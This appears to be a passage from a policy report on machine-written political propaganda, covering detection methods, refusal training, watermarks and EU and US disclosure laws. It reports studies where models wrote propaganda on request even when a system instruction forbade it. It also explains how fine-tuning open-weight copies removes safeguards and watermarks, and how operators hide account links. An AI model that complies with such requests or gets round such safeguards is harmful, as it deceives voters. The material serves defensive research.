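Software has trouble classifying the volunteers because they post the same words at about the same time, as a troll farm might. Viral trends and shared identities can also make strangers act alike, according to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026). The volunteers are within the rules because each is a real person speaking openly, but the campaign would probably break them if each volunteer also ran accounts for two invented neighbours.

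Facebook has sometimes acted against networks of real people too. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Facebook announces new policy against coordinated social harm* (2021) reports that the company shut down much of a German network promoting the Querdenken conspiracy theory, which had fuelled resistance to pandemic restrictions. The new policy applied whether or not identities were fake, and it required Facebook to decide whether a movement was harmful. Facebook can largely avoid that judgement when it enforces a rule about false identities.

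A text detector might flag the second-language writer but would probably find nothing in the fifty personas' posts, because a person typed them.

### How weak evidence adds up

A detector that is nearly useless on one post can still help with an account that has posted hundreds of times. CTEC said in 2019 that flagging even 1% or 2% of a source's output is informative.

Suppose a detector flags 2% of a model's posts and 0.1% of a person's. If q is the chance of a flag on any one post, the chance that an account with n posts gets five or more flags is:

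1 − [the sum, for i from 0 to 4, of C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ]

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i posts out of n, and the sum is the chance of four flags or fewer. For an account with 500 posts:

| Who writes the posts | Average number of flags | Chance of five or more flags |
|---|---|---|
| A model | 10 | 97% |
| A person | 0.5 | 0.017% |

The rule still wrongly flags about 170 of every million people. If a platform has a million accounts and 10,000 are machine-run, the rule catches about 9,700 of them, and 98% of the accounts it flags are machine-run. If only 100 are machine-run, it catches 97 and still wrongly flags about 170 people.

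The calculation also assumes that flags are independent, but a person's writing habits can make repeated flags more likely. Suppose 1,000 of every million people write in a way that the detector flags 2% of the time, perhaps because they use AI to polish their posts. The average flag rate for people barely changes, but about 970 of those 1,000 would get five or more flags. The total number of false positives per million people would rise from 170 to about 1,140.

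The rule works poorly on accounts with few posts. A machine-run account with 50 posts has only about a 0.3% chance of reaching five flags. Fifty such accounts would have 2,500 posts and about 50 flags, while 2,500 posts by people would have two or three. But investigators can add up the flags only if they already suspect the accounts belong together, and evidence for that usually has to come from outside the text.

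### Signals outside the text

Investigators can examine when accounts post, whom they follow and repost, how they have changed over time, and which devices and internet connections they use. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that posed as local media before Hungary's election. The operators created some of its pages months in advance, filled them with real news, and renamed them all at the same time just before the campaign. Each page might have looked ordinary on its own, but independent publishers would be unlikely to rename dormant pages simultaneously.

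Only the platforms can see the internet addresses, login patterns and devices behind accounts. DiResta explains that such records might convince a platform that a network operates from China without showing who runs it or whether the government directs it. Operators also try to hide the links between their accounts. An Iranian network that Meta removed used proxy connections and clean devices to reduce the overlap.

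Outside researchers rely on public behaviour. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on fox8, the cryptocurrency network that used ChatGPT, and on 32 other influence campaigns on Twitter. Each test had equal numbers of campaign and genuine accounts. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

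| What the method compares | fox8 | Average of the 32 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts the accounts repost | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| When the accounts are active | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Which hashtags they use | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| How their behaviour changes | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Reposts and timing identified the fox8 network almost perfectly, even though ChatGPT wrote its posts. That result may be too favourable, because the genuine accounts used for comparison came from collections put together between 2017 and 2019. If their posts also date from then, they could hardly have reposted the same material as fox8, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet.

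The method that did best on the other campaigns turns each account's activity into a string of symbols for posting, reposting, replying and pausing, and for content such as links and hashtags. It divides the string into sessions, measures how much each session differs from the one before, and gives a classifier the distribution of those differences. But the classifier learned from labelled accounts in the same campaign it was tested on, so the test measured its ability to find more members of a known network, which is easier than discovering a new one.

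### Finding IRA accounts from public data

In *Still Out There* (2019), Im, Chandrasekharan and colleagues tested whether researchers could find Internet Research Agency accounts without the platforms' private records. They took 2,286 IRA accounts whose chosen language was English and 171,291 randomly selected American accounts, with up to 200 recent tweets from each. Their classifier used the account's age and followers, its posting habits, the languages it tweeted in and the words it used.

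The classifier found 83.5% of the trolls among accounts held out from training, and 78.5% of the accounts it flagged were trolls. Its AUC was 0.989. About one in 76 accounts in this data was a troll. On a platform where only one in 760 was, about a quarter of flagged accounts would be trolls at the same error rates.

Most of the classifier's success came from vocabulary, which alone gave an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for posting habits and 0.74 for profile details. One of the most distinctive terms was "fukushima2015", which occurred 12,498 times in the trolls' tweets and once in everyone else's. The classifier had partly learned what the IRA was writing about at the time, and a new operation would write about other subjects. Im and colleagues also counted small words such as "the", which non-native speakers use at different rates from native speakers. These words alone gave an AUC of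 0.86, but a language model that writes fluent English would probably remove that clue.

The team then ran the classifier on 39,103 accounts that had recently mentioned 57 prominent political journalists. It flagged 1,466 of them, or 3.7%. Three trained raters examined 50 flagged accounts and 50 others without knowing which were which. For 35 of the 50 flagged accounts (70%), at least two raters thought the account was probably a troll. Im and colleagues used this rate to estimate that trolls made up 2.6% of the journalists' mentions.

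That estimate is shaky because nobody knew which accounts belonged to the IRA. The raters looked for signs such as constant political tweeting and inflammatory hashtags, and the classifier used similar evidence, so both could have mistaken the same sincere partisan for an IRA account. The raters' average rating was above the midpoint for only 25 of the 50 flagged accounts. People who write to political journalists are also probably far more political than the random Americans in the training data. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random sampling inflates the scores of bot detectors and recommends testing them on genuine users who post as often as bots do.

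The flagged accounts scored low on Botometer, a tool for detecting automated accounts, as one would expect if IRA staff ran them by hand. Im and colleagues argue that platforms should do at least as well as their classifier because platforms also have private records.

### Which signals survive when every post is unique

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, hid synthetic campaigns in real data from Telegram, a messaging service with public broadcast channels. The data contained 1.07 million messages from 195 channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. Each campaign had five, ten or 20 invented channels. For each channel, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day, plus either one or four that promoted a fictional claim. The researchers measured how well different signals separated the campaign's channels from the real ones.

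| Signal | AUC when the campaign has this trait | AUC when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts at the same time | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| The same link | 1.00 | No useful information |

All three detect the behaviour they look for well, but do no better than guessing when it is absent. Shared vocabulary was more robust, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 on reworded posts about a distinctive name and 0.74 to 0.80 on vaguer claims.

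Similarity of meaning worked best. A program converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a sentence and its Russian translation get similar lists. It counts the pairs of closely matching posts that two channels publish within six hours of each other, and adjusts for how much they post:

strength of the tie = matching pairs / √(posts by channel 1 × posts by channel 2)

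If two small channels publish 100 posts each and have 40 matching pairs, their tie is 40/100, or 0.4. Two news channels with 2,500 posts each might have 200 matching pairs because they cover the same events, but their tie is only 0.08. Without dividing by the number of posts, large news channels looked more suspicious than the campaigns.

This method identified every campaign that promoted its claim four times a day per channel, including those that mixed Russian and English. It did much worse on campaigns that posted a vague claim once a day, where on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. In the hardest case, catching eight of the ten campaign channels meant also flagging 16.6% of the real ones, or roughly 30 channels.

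The errors also varied by political alignment. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of Iran-aligned channels, 16% of pro-Russian ones, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. When it compared vocabulary instead of meaning, it wrongly flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran. There were only eight Israeli channels, so these rates are rough. Channels that relay the same official sources naturally resemble one another, so a detector can wrongly flag them as a covert campaign.

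When Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a fully simulated version of Telegram, every detector failed. A language model also wrote the background posts in this version, and the typical channel's similarity score was about 40 times as high as in the real data. If many more real people start writing with the same few models, campaigns may become harder to detect on real platforms too.

Reposts may be a more durable signal. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which ten AI agents promoted a candidate among 40 ordinary users, also played by AI. When the ten agents were told who their teammates were, they coordinated almost as strongly as when they held regular planning sessions. They formed a denser network and reposted more of the same material. Agents that know about one another may therefore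 leave a visible pattern even if no one plans it, though they may behave differently on a real platform.

Evidence from real campaigns supports the same conclusion. Meta identified some form of generative AI in every covert network in its 2026 report, and it says it found the networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. The largest was an influence-for-hire operation based in Israel, with 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its automated accounts used AI to write comments suited to each post, but they still had to comment on the accounts they were promoting, a pattern that varied wording can't hide. These cases can't show how well Meta's methods work overall, because they include only the networks that Meta caught.

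### Whether consistency gives a persona away

Olejnik suggests that defenders look for accounts whose style and opinions stay unnaturally stable across topics. In his persona experiment, the ideology score of a typical persona varied by only about 6% around its average. But he didn't measure human posters, so it isn't clear that 6% is unusually low. He also cites research in which most models expressed values less consistently than people do, and his own personas became more extreme when they had an opponent.

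The comparison by Ariyarathne and colleagues partly supports the idea. Genuine accounts changed their behaviour moderately from one period to the next, while bots changed either very little or a great deal. The IRA persona TEN_GOP switched between ordinary-looking and repetitive activity. Both extreme stability and extreme change are therefore warning signs. The comparison measured actions and types of content, such as links and hashtags, but not opinions. The fox8 bots varied their content more than people did, contrary to what Olejnik's suggestion would imply.

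An account's consistency is weak evidence of automation, and a detector that relied on it might flag activists who have repeated the same message for years. Similarity between accounts is more promising. Ariyarathne and colleagues found that accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, though the pattern differed between campaigns.

### What platforms do with the findings

Meta takes down each network as a whole so that the remaining accounts can't carry on. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) reports that Meta removed more than 50 networks in the year to October 2019. Such cases depend on investigators, but there are far too many ordinary fake accounts to investigate each one. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that TikTok's US business removed more than 14 million fake accounts in the second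 quarter of 2026 and blocked nearly 65 million spam accounts at sign-up.

False positives are more serious when removal is automatic. A rule with 170 false positives per million people would wrongly flag 170,000 people on a platform with a billion users. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. A platform can reduce the harm by limiting a suspicious account's reach or asking for verification while a person reviews the account.

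Platforms can also limit how often an account posts. This restrains a single bot but does less against a large network. With a limit of 50 posts a day, the 1,259 accounts in the Israeli operation could still have published almost 63,000 a day. A much lower limit would affect genuine users. In the study by Im and colleagues, the accounts that the classifier didn't flag averaged 27 tweets a day, and the flagged ones averaged 42.

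Proof of personhood would make large networks of fake accounts harder to build. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who hasn't already registered, then gives them a digital credential. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. With suitable cryptography, the holder can prove to a platform that they have a credential without revealing their name. The platform can limit each credential to one account, so an operator with fifty personas would need credentials from fifty people.

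Operators could still rent or buy credentials. Some fake profiles in one network that Meta removed seem to have come from account farms, which suggests a market for credentials could develop too. The IRA had more than a thousand employees, each of whom could have honestly registered for a credential. A credential also doesn't show who or what wrote a post.

How much anonymity users lose depends on the design. Cryptography can stop a platform from learning a user's name, but the issuer still has to check each person, and a government might force it to reveal who registered. A badly designed system could also let platforms link someone's accounts across sites. Losing anonymity would harm dissidents and whistleblowers most. People without the required documents or access to a scanner could lose the ability to post. Making the credential optional would avoid this, but users might come to distrust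 anyone without one.

### What outside researchers can see

Platforms used to share data on the networks they removed, which let others check their claims. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers 705,864 tweets from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterms. DiResta, who worked on the analysis at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reports that 592,333 of the tweets (84%) had no likes. The networks would have seemed far more successful if judged only by how many tweets they posted.

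Outside researchers' access to platform data has since shrunk. Twitter, now X, ended researchers' free access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. Im and colleagues had used about 30 million tweets from ordinary accounts, which would now be much harder to collect. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, its first public takedown in years, according to DiResta. Only 200 of the accounts were posting about American AI and energy policy. Without the posts and their engagement figures, outsiders can't tell whether anyone paid attention. Meta still publishes technical indicators from the networks it removes, and these help other companies recognise the same operators.

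Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to provide this access. Since October 2025, researchers can also apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would threaten its security or trade secrets.

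This second route could let researchers study connections between accounts that aren't visible in public posts, though privacy rules may restrict access to login and device records. It covers only research on risks in the EU, so a study of a campaign aimed solely at American voters would probably not qualify.

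## Controls on models, watermarks and disclosure rules

Developers and governments can act before there are posts to detect, by withholding a model, training it not to write propaganda, marking its output, or requiring people to disclose its use. These controls work only if the propagandist needs something from someone else or obeys the rules. They are hardest to apply to a person who downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on partisan posts and runs the copy privately, as most of the GPT-2 experimenters did.

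### Withholding the model

Withholding a model works only while a propagandist can't build or obtain an equally good one. OpenAI tried this in 2019 by releasing GPT-2 one size at a time.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Political experiments with that size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Weiss's public comments, NotRealNews, CommunityLM |
| May | 355 million | FireEye's troll posts, Trumpy |
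| August | 774 million | Kreps and colleagues' credibility tests (early access) |
| November | 1.5 billion | Kreps and colleagues' credibility and border-wall tests (early access) |

OpenAI feared fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so the company wanted to see what people did with each size before it published the next. Solaiman and colleagues add that the delay gave researchers time to prepare defences and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. In May, OpenAI also published sample texts from all four models, so that others could train detectors on the output of models they couldn't yet download.

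Four research organisations got early access to GPT-2: Cornell, Middlebury, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. The Oregon team looked for bias in the model's output, and the Texas team studied how detectable the output was after fine-tuning. The agreements took a lot of negotiation, and each additional partner made a leak more likely.

The delay gave little protection, because students were soon able to replicate GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, intended to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs, partly to prove that it could be done. In their slides, Tully and Foster put the cost of pre-training GPT-2 at $43,000, which a government could easily afford, though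 it is a lot for a student. OpenAI concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because it had already described the model and people who were determined enough could reproduce it.

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential misusers into three tiers: people with few skills, people who could program well enough to build a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state agencies. They expected staged release to hold back mainly the first two. The people they saw discussing misuse on public forums seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. The researchers attributed this discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest the company was worried about. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but they had no good way to monitor the third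 tier.

Another weakness, shown in the table, is that most of the demonstrations that worked best used the two smallest models. Weiss needed only the smallest for the comments on Idaho's Medicaid proposal that he submitted to a federal website in October 2019, when the largest was still unavailable. OpenAI had released the smallest model on the first day, and it was good enough for short political texts.

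The argument for the delay is that nobody knew this in February 2019, and a developer can't take back weights once people have copied them. The nine-month wait did little harm to OpenAI but more to outside researchers, especially those who couldn't afford to train their own model. Zellers and colleagues also argued that defenders needed strong generators too. On balance, the delay was a reasonable precaution, though it probably prevented very little propaganda.

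### How developers decide on open weights now

Developers still decide for themselves whether to publish a model's weights, but the risk of propaganda seems to influence that decision less than it did in 2019. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is safe to release. It planned to address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Four months later it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

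That kind of test accounts for private fine-tuning, but OpenAI's treatment of persuasion doesn't. Usage rules and investigations work on ChatGPT, where the company can see what people do, but not on a downloaded copy of gpt-oss.

Governments have mostly let developers decide whether to release model weights. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised monitoring the risks of open weights rather than restricting their release. The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable models, including open ones, but doesn't require them to get permission before releasing a model.

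Stricter limits on publishing model weights would now come too late to restrict access to models that can write persuasive short political posts. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that anyone can download was about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo. People would keep the copies they have even if every developer stopped publishing weights.

### Training a model not to write propaganda

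A developer can try to ensure that a published model will not or cannot write propaganda. This assumes that the propagandist will use the model without modifying it.

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) tested how readily models write propaganda when asked. They took one-sentence claims from 1,000 news articles and asked three models for a persuasive, propaganda-style article on each claim. A classifier labelled 99% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o as propaganda, 99% of those by Mistral Small 3 and 77% of those by Meta's Llama 3.1. Three trained annotators checked 200 of the Llama articles, and the classifier agreed closely with each annotator.

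The models also overused some rhetorical techniques. A second set of classifiers counted techniques such as name-calling, loaded language and appeals to fear. GPT-4o appealed to fear about four times as often as human propagandists and used flag-waving about three times as often. Other researchers found similar exaggeration when models imitated partisan social-media users.

Several models refused the same request, including OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4, so a company's newer models don't always refuse more reliably. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the exact rates have probably changed. But a propagandist needs only one model that complies. Olejnik's four models, which ran on ordinary hardware, never refused in 11,520 attempts. Olejnik calculates that the true refusal rate under those conditions is very unlikely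 to be above 0.026%.

Jose and colleagues gave GPT-4o standing instructions to be factual and not to produce propaganda. When the user then asked for propaganda, the classifier still labelled 99% of the articles as propaganda.

Training helped much more. The team built pairs of articles on the same claim, one propagandistic and one plain, and used them to train Llama 3.1 in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only the plain articles, and the model learns to predict them.
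- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both, and raises the probability of the plain article relative to the propagandistic one.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both jobs at once. It adds a term to the ordinary training loss that penalises the model when the odds of the propagandistic article are high compared with those of the plain one.

They then asked each version for propaganda on 250 new claims.

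| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classed as propaganda | Rhetorical techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

When the researchers asked the original Llama for an article that was *not* propaganda, the classifier still labelled 14.4% of the results as propaganda, so ORPO's 10% is below that baseline. After ORPO or SFT, articles requested as propaganda were labelled propaganda about as often as ordinary articles from the original model.

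The training may not have made the articles harmless. The models learned to write about the same claim in a plainer style, but a plain article can still argue for a false or one-sided claim. Hackenburg and colleagues found that emotional language didn't predict how persuasive a message was, but in their larger study of chatbots, dense information did. Removing the loaded language might therefore leave much of the persuasive effect in place. Jose and colleagues measured style and did not test whether the articles changed readers' opinions. They also tested articles, which have more room for rhetorical techniques than a partisan tweet.

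Private copies are the bigger problem, because people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards with further training. Jose and colleagues didn't test their safeguards against this, but other researchers have tried to build ones that resist it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained a model against simulated retraining and reported that the safeguards held up much better than earlier ones. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then examined this kind of defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail.

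Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training has been harder to undo than training a model to withhold it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data. The resulting models stayed poor at the subject through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text.

Filtering training data works less well for partisan writing than for dangerous biology. Biology of that kind is a narrow subject, and a developer can remove it without ruining the model. Political opinion runs through news, history, forums and fiction, so a model trained on none of it would be of little use. Someone fine-tuning on five million tweets would add the partisan style anyway. Developers also have no clear line to draw, since CommunityLM, which was built to help people understand the other party, and a propagandist's model could have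 the same training data.

### What a hosted service can do

A company that keeps its weights private and rents out the model can train it to refuse requests, monitor how customers use it, ban accounts, and change or withdraw the model. Olejnik notes that OpenAI retired several GPT-3-era models in January 2024 and removed a preview of GPT-4.5 in July 2025. A company cannot withdraw a model this way once a propagandist has a copy on their own computer.

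Bans alone add little to an operator's costs. Under Musser's middle assumptions, replacing a banned account costs about $7, or 0.7 cents a post. A usable machine-written post costs 7 to 9 cents, so bans raise the cost per post by about a tenth at most.

Operators who use a hosted model risk exposure. From the service's records, the company's investigators can learn who the targets are, which accounts belong together and what the operators report to their superiors, as happened with the Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026. Olejnik expected covert operators to avoid hosted models for this reason. Several used ChatGPT anyway, so the control has caught real campaigns, but only those whose operators chose convenience over secrecy.

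Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The company can inspect the training texts, which it can't do when someone fine-tunes a private copy, but the texts may look innocent. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's politics by fine-tuning it on economics answers in which a propaganda filter would have found nothing.

### How a watermark works

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from writing propaganda. It leaves a statistical pattern in the text so that a program can recognise it later. The best-known method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It changes the sampling step:

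1. Before choosing each token, the program feeds the previous token and a secret key into a random-number generator.
2. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ (gamma), often a half. With GPT-2's vocabulary, that would be about 25,000 tokens on each list.
3. It raises the scores of all the green tokens slightly and then samples as usual.
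4. It repeats this for the next token, with new lists.

Readers shouldn't notice the watermark, because there are usually several good words to choose from and some of them will be "green", meaning the watermark favors them. Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

A larger boost makes the pattern stronger. A boost of 1 multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by e, or about 2.7. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 50%, it rises to 2.7/(2.7 + 1), or 73%. But if the model assigns a probability of 99% to "Trump" as the next token, and "Trump" is red, that probability falls only to about 97%. The watermark is therefore weak in names, slogans and set phrases, which are common in political posts.

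To test a text, the program compares the number of green tokens with the number it would expect by chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens and T is the total number. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation, or how much the count typically varies in text without a watermark. Two texts with the same share of green tokens can give very different results:

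| | 30 tokens | 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Green tokens found | 22 | 220 |
| Green tokens expected by chance | 15 | 150 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| z | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Chance that unmarked text does as well | 0.8% | Less than one in a trillion |

A text ten times as long, with the same share of green tokens, has a z-score √10, or about 3.2, times as high, so a short post gives only weak evidence of a watermark. If 10,000 of a million 30-token posts carried the watermark and humans wrote the rest, a rule that flagged posts with at least 22 green tokens would wrongly flag about 8,000 human posts. Even if the rule caught every watermarked post, more than four in ten flagged posts would be human.

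A stricter rule that flags only texts with a z-score of at least 4 would wrongly flag about 30 of the 990,000 human posts. A text that is 73% green needs about 74 tokens to reach that score. A full-length tweet of 280 characters has about 70, so most posts would be too short to reach it.

A watermark in a single post is weak evidence, but combining an account's posts solves much of this problem. Ten posts that each have 22 green tokens out of 30 give as much evidence as one text with 220 out of 300, as long as the program doesn't count repeated phrases twice. A watermark could therefore be strong evidence that a particular model wrote the posts of an account that posts every day, but it wouldn't show that anyone was deceiving readers.

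### Whether a watermark survives in a private copy

The green-list method is part of the program that samples from the model, not the model itself, and the owner of a private copy runs that program. A company can watermark everything its hosted service writes, but a propagandist who downloads the weights can use ordinary sampling software, as most people do, and the text will have no watermark.

Researchers have tried to build watermarks into a model's parameters rather than add them during sampling. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate the output of a watermarked model. The trained models produced a detectable watermark under ordinary sampling, but it faded when the researchers fine-tuned them further on normal text.

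In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested whether several watermarking methods survive routine changes to open models, such as fine-tuning, merging two models, or storing the parameters less precisely to save memory. They concluded that none of the existing methods was durable.

Fine-tuning a watermarked model on partisan tweets weakens the watermark because people wrote the tweets without favoring the tokens on its green list. About half of the tokens in the tweets are green by chance, and the model learns this lack of a pattern along with the tweets' style. A propagandist would therefore weaken the watermark even without knowing it existed. Researchers may yet find a more durable method, but it would have to survive the fine-tuning that makes the model useful for imitating partisans.

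### The European disclosure rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes marking and labelling a legal duty. It distinguishes a provider, who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use, from a deployer, who uses one. Three of its duties affect political text:

| Who | Duty | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system that talks to people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
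| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can recognise it | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Deployer who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Label the text so that readers can see it | 2 August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these duties, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Under the guidelines, matters of public interest include politics, public services and health. Informing the public includes communicating opinions as well as facts, so a machine-written post arguing for a border wall would probably need a label. A message in a small private chat group wouldn't need one, because it isn't published.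 Text written before August 2026 also needs a label if someone publishes it afterwards.

The main exemption from labelling is for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer has to examine the substance and at least check the facts, and readers should be able to find out who is responsible. A newspaper that thoroughly edits an AI-written article would qualify, but a troll-farm employee who approves machine-written posts every few seconds would not, nor would the editor of a fake news site who only corrects the grammar. The exemption could also cover articles like the ones Iranian operators placed in real outlets under invented names, if the outlets' editors had checked the articles properly but not realized the author was fake.

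Other exemptions cover scientific research and purely personal, non-professional use. Under the second, someone who runs a private model as a hobby and posts its output to support a candidate may not have to label anything, while a paid campaigner who does the same would. Providers don't have to mark text when their system only assists with standard editing.

On paper, EU law covers privately retrained models. A company that retrains an existing system and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system and must mark its output. A covert operator would still be a deployer, even if it argued that it wasn't a provider because it never put its name to the system. The law also applies to operators outside the EU if they intend their posts to reach people there. A Russian troll farm that aims machine-written posts at German voters is therefore legally obliged to label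 them. If its bots reply to people, their provider must also design them to disclose that they are AI.

No troll farm will label its text as machine-written, because a label would defeat the purpose of its fake identities. The law depends on the publisher being identifiable and having something to lose. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the limit is whichever is lower. A firm with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €30,000. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities will do most of the enforcement. Before they can fine anyone for a missing label, they have to show that a machine wrote the text and find out who ran it, and both are difficult when the model is a private copy.

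The rules also leave a gap for private copies of a model, because they apply to complete AI systems, including free and open-source ones, but not to a bare model that others can build into a system. The Commission only encourages developers who publish weights to include marking. Platforms that just carry other people's text don't count as deployers, although the Commission encourages them to preserve labels and marks.

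### The code of practice

The European Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies that sign and follow it can more easily show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. The code has one section for providers and another for deployers. According to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, model developers may also sign the provider section, even though the law doesn't bind them directly. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

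In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, Garina (2026) writes that providers promise to mark their output, give people a way to check for the marks, test how well the marking and checking work, and keep records for the authorities. The law requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other companies' systems. No single technique meets all four requirements, so the code recommends combining techniques, such as a watermark and metadata (information stored alongside the content).

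Combining marking methods, such as metadata and watermarks, helps less with text than with pictures. A photograph can carry metadata in its file, but text loses its metadata when someone copies it into a post. The watermark is the main method left, and it is weak at thirty tokens. The guidelines exempt very short output, such as single words and captions, from marking, but not ordinary posts. However, providers only have to do what is technically feasible, so regulators may have to accept unreliable marks on short posts.

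In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), Google reports that it has been partnering with OpenAI, Apple, NVIDIA and others as part of its work on tools such as its SynthID watermark. Google has published a version of SynthID for text. Such cooperation could make it easier to recognise text from the large hosted services. It would not mark text from a private copy of a model, but investigators could more often rule out the large services as the source.

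### American state laws

Most American state laws on AI in elections deal with faked images, audio and video. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to mark the images, audio and video their systems generate, but not the text.

An older Californian law, in force since July 2019, does cover text. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California to influence their vote, if the operator intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity. An operator who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law applies on websites and apps with at least 10 million American visitors or users a month.

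California's rule defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, automated. This covers Trumpy, which posted every hour on its own. It doesn't clearly cover fifty fake accounts whose owner generates a post for each with a private model and pastes it in by hand. The European rule depends on whether a person or a model wrote the text, and California's on whether a person or a program runs the account, so the same operation could break one and comply with the other.

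### Whether a label weakens a message

Labels may not make machine-written posts less persuasive, even if everyone uses them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support for the policies by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how far opinions moved.

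In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found a larger effect on belief. Nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain rated news headlines. They judged headlines labelled "AI-generated" less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

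The two results are compatible because readers can weigh an argument for themselves, whoever wrote it, but have to take a headline on trust. A label might therefore do more against a post that reports an invented event than against one that argues for a policy. The penalty for true headlines harms honest publishers who follow the rules.

Neither experiment tested faked consensus, the case where a label should matter most. A label could stop readers from counting ten machine-written posts as the views of ten neighbours, even if it didn't make any single post less persuasive.

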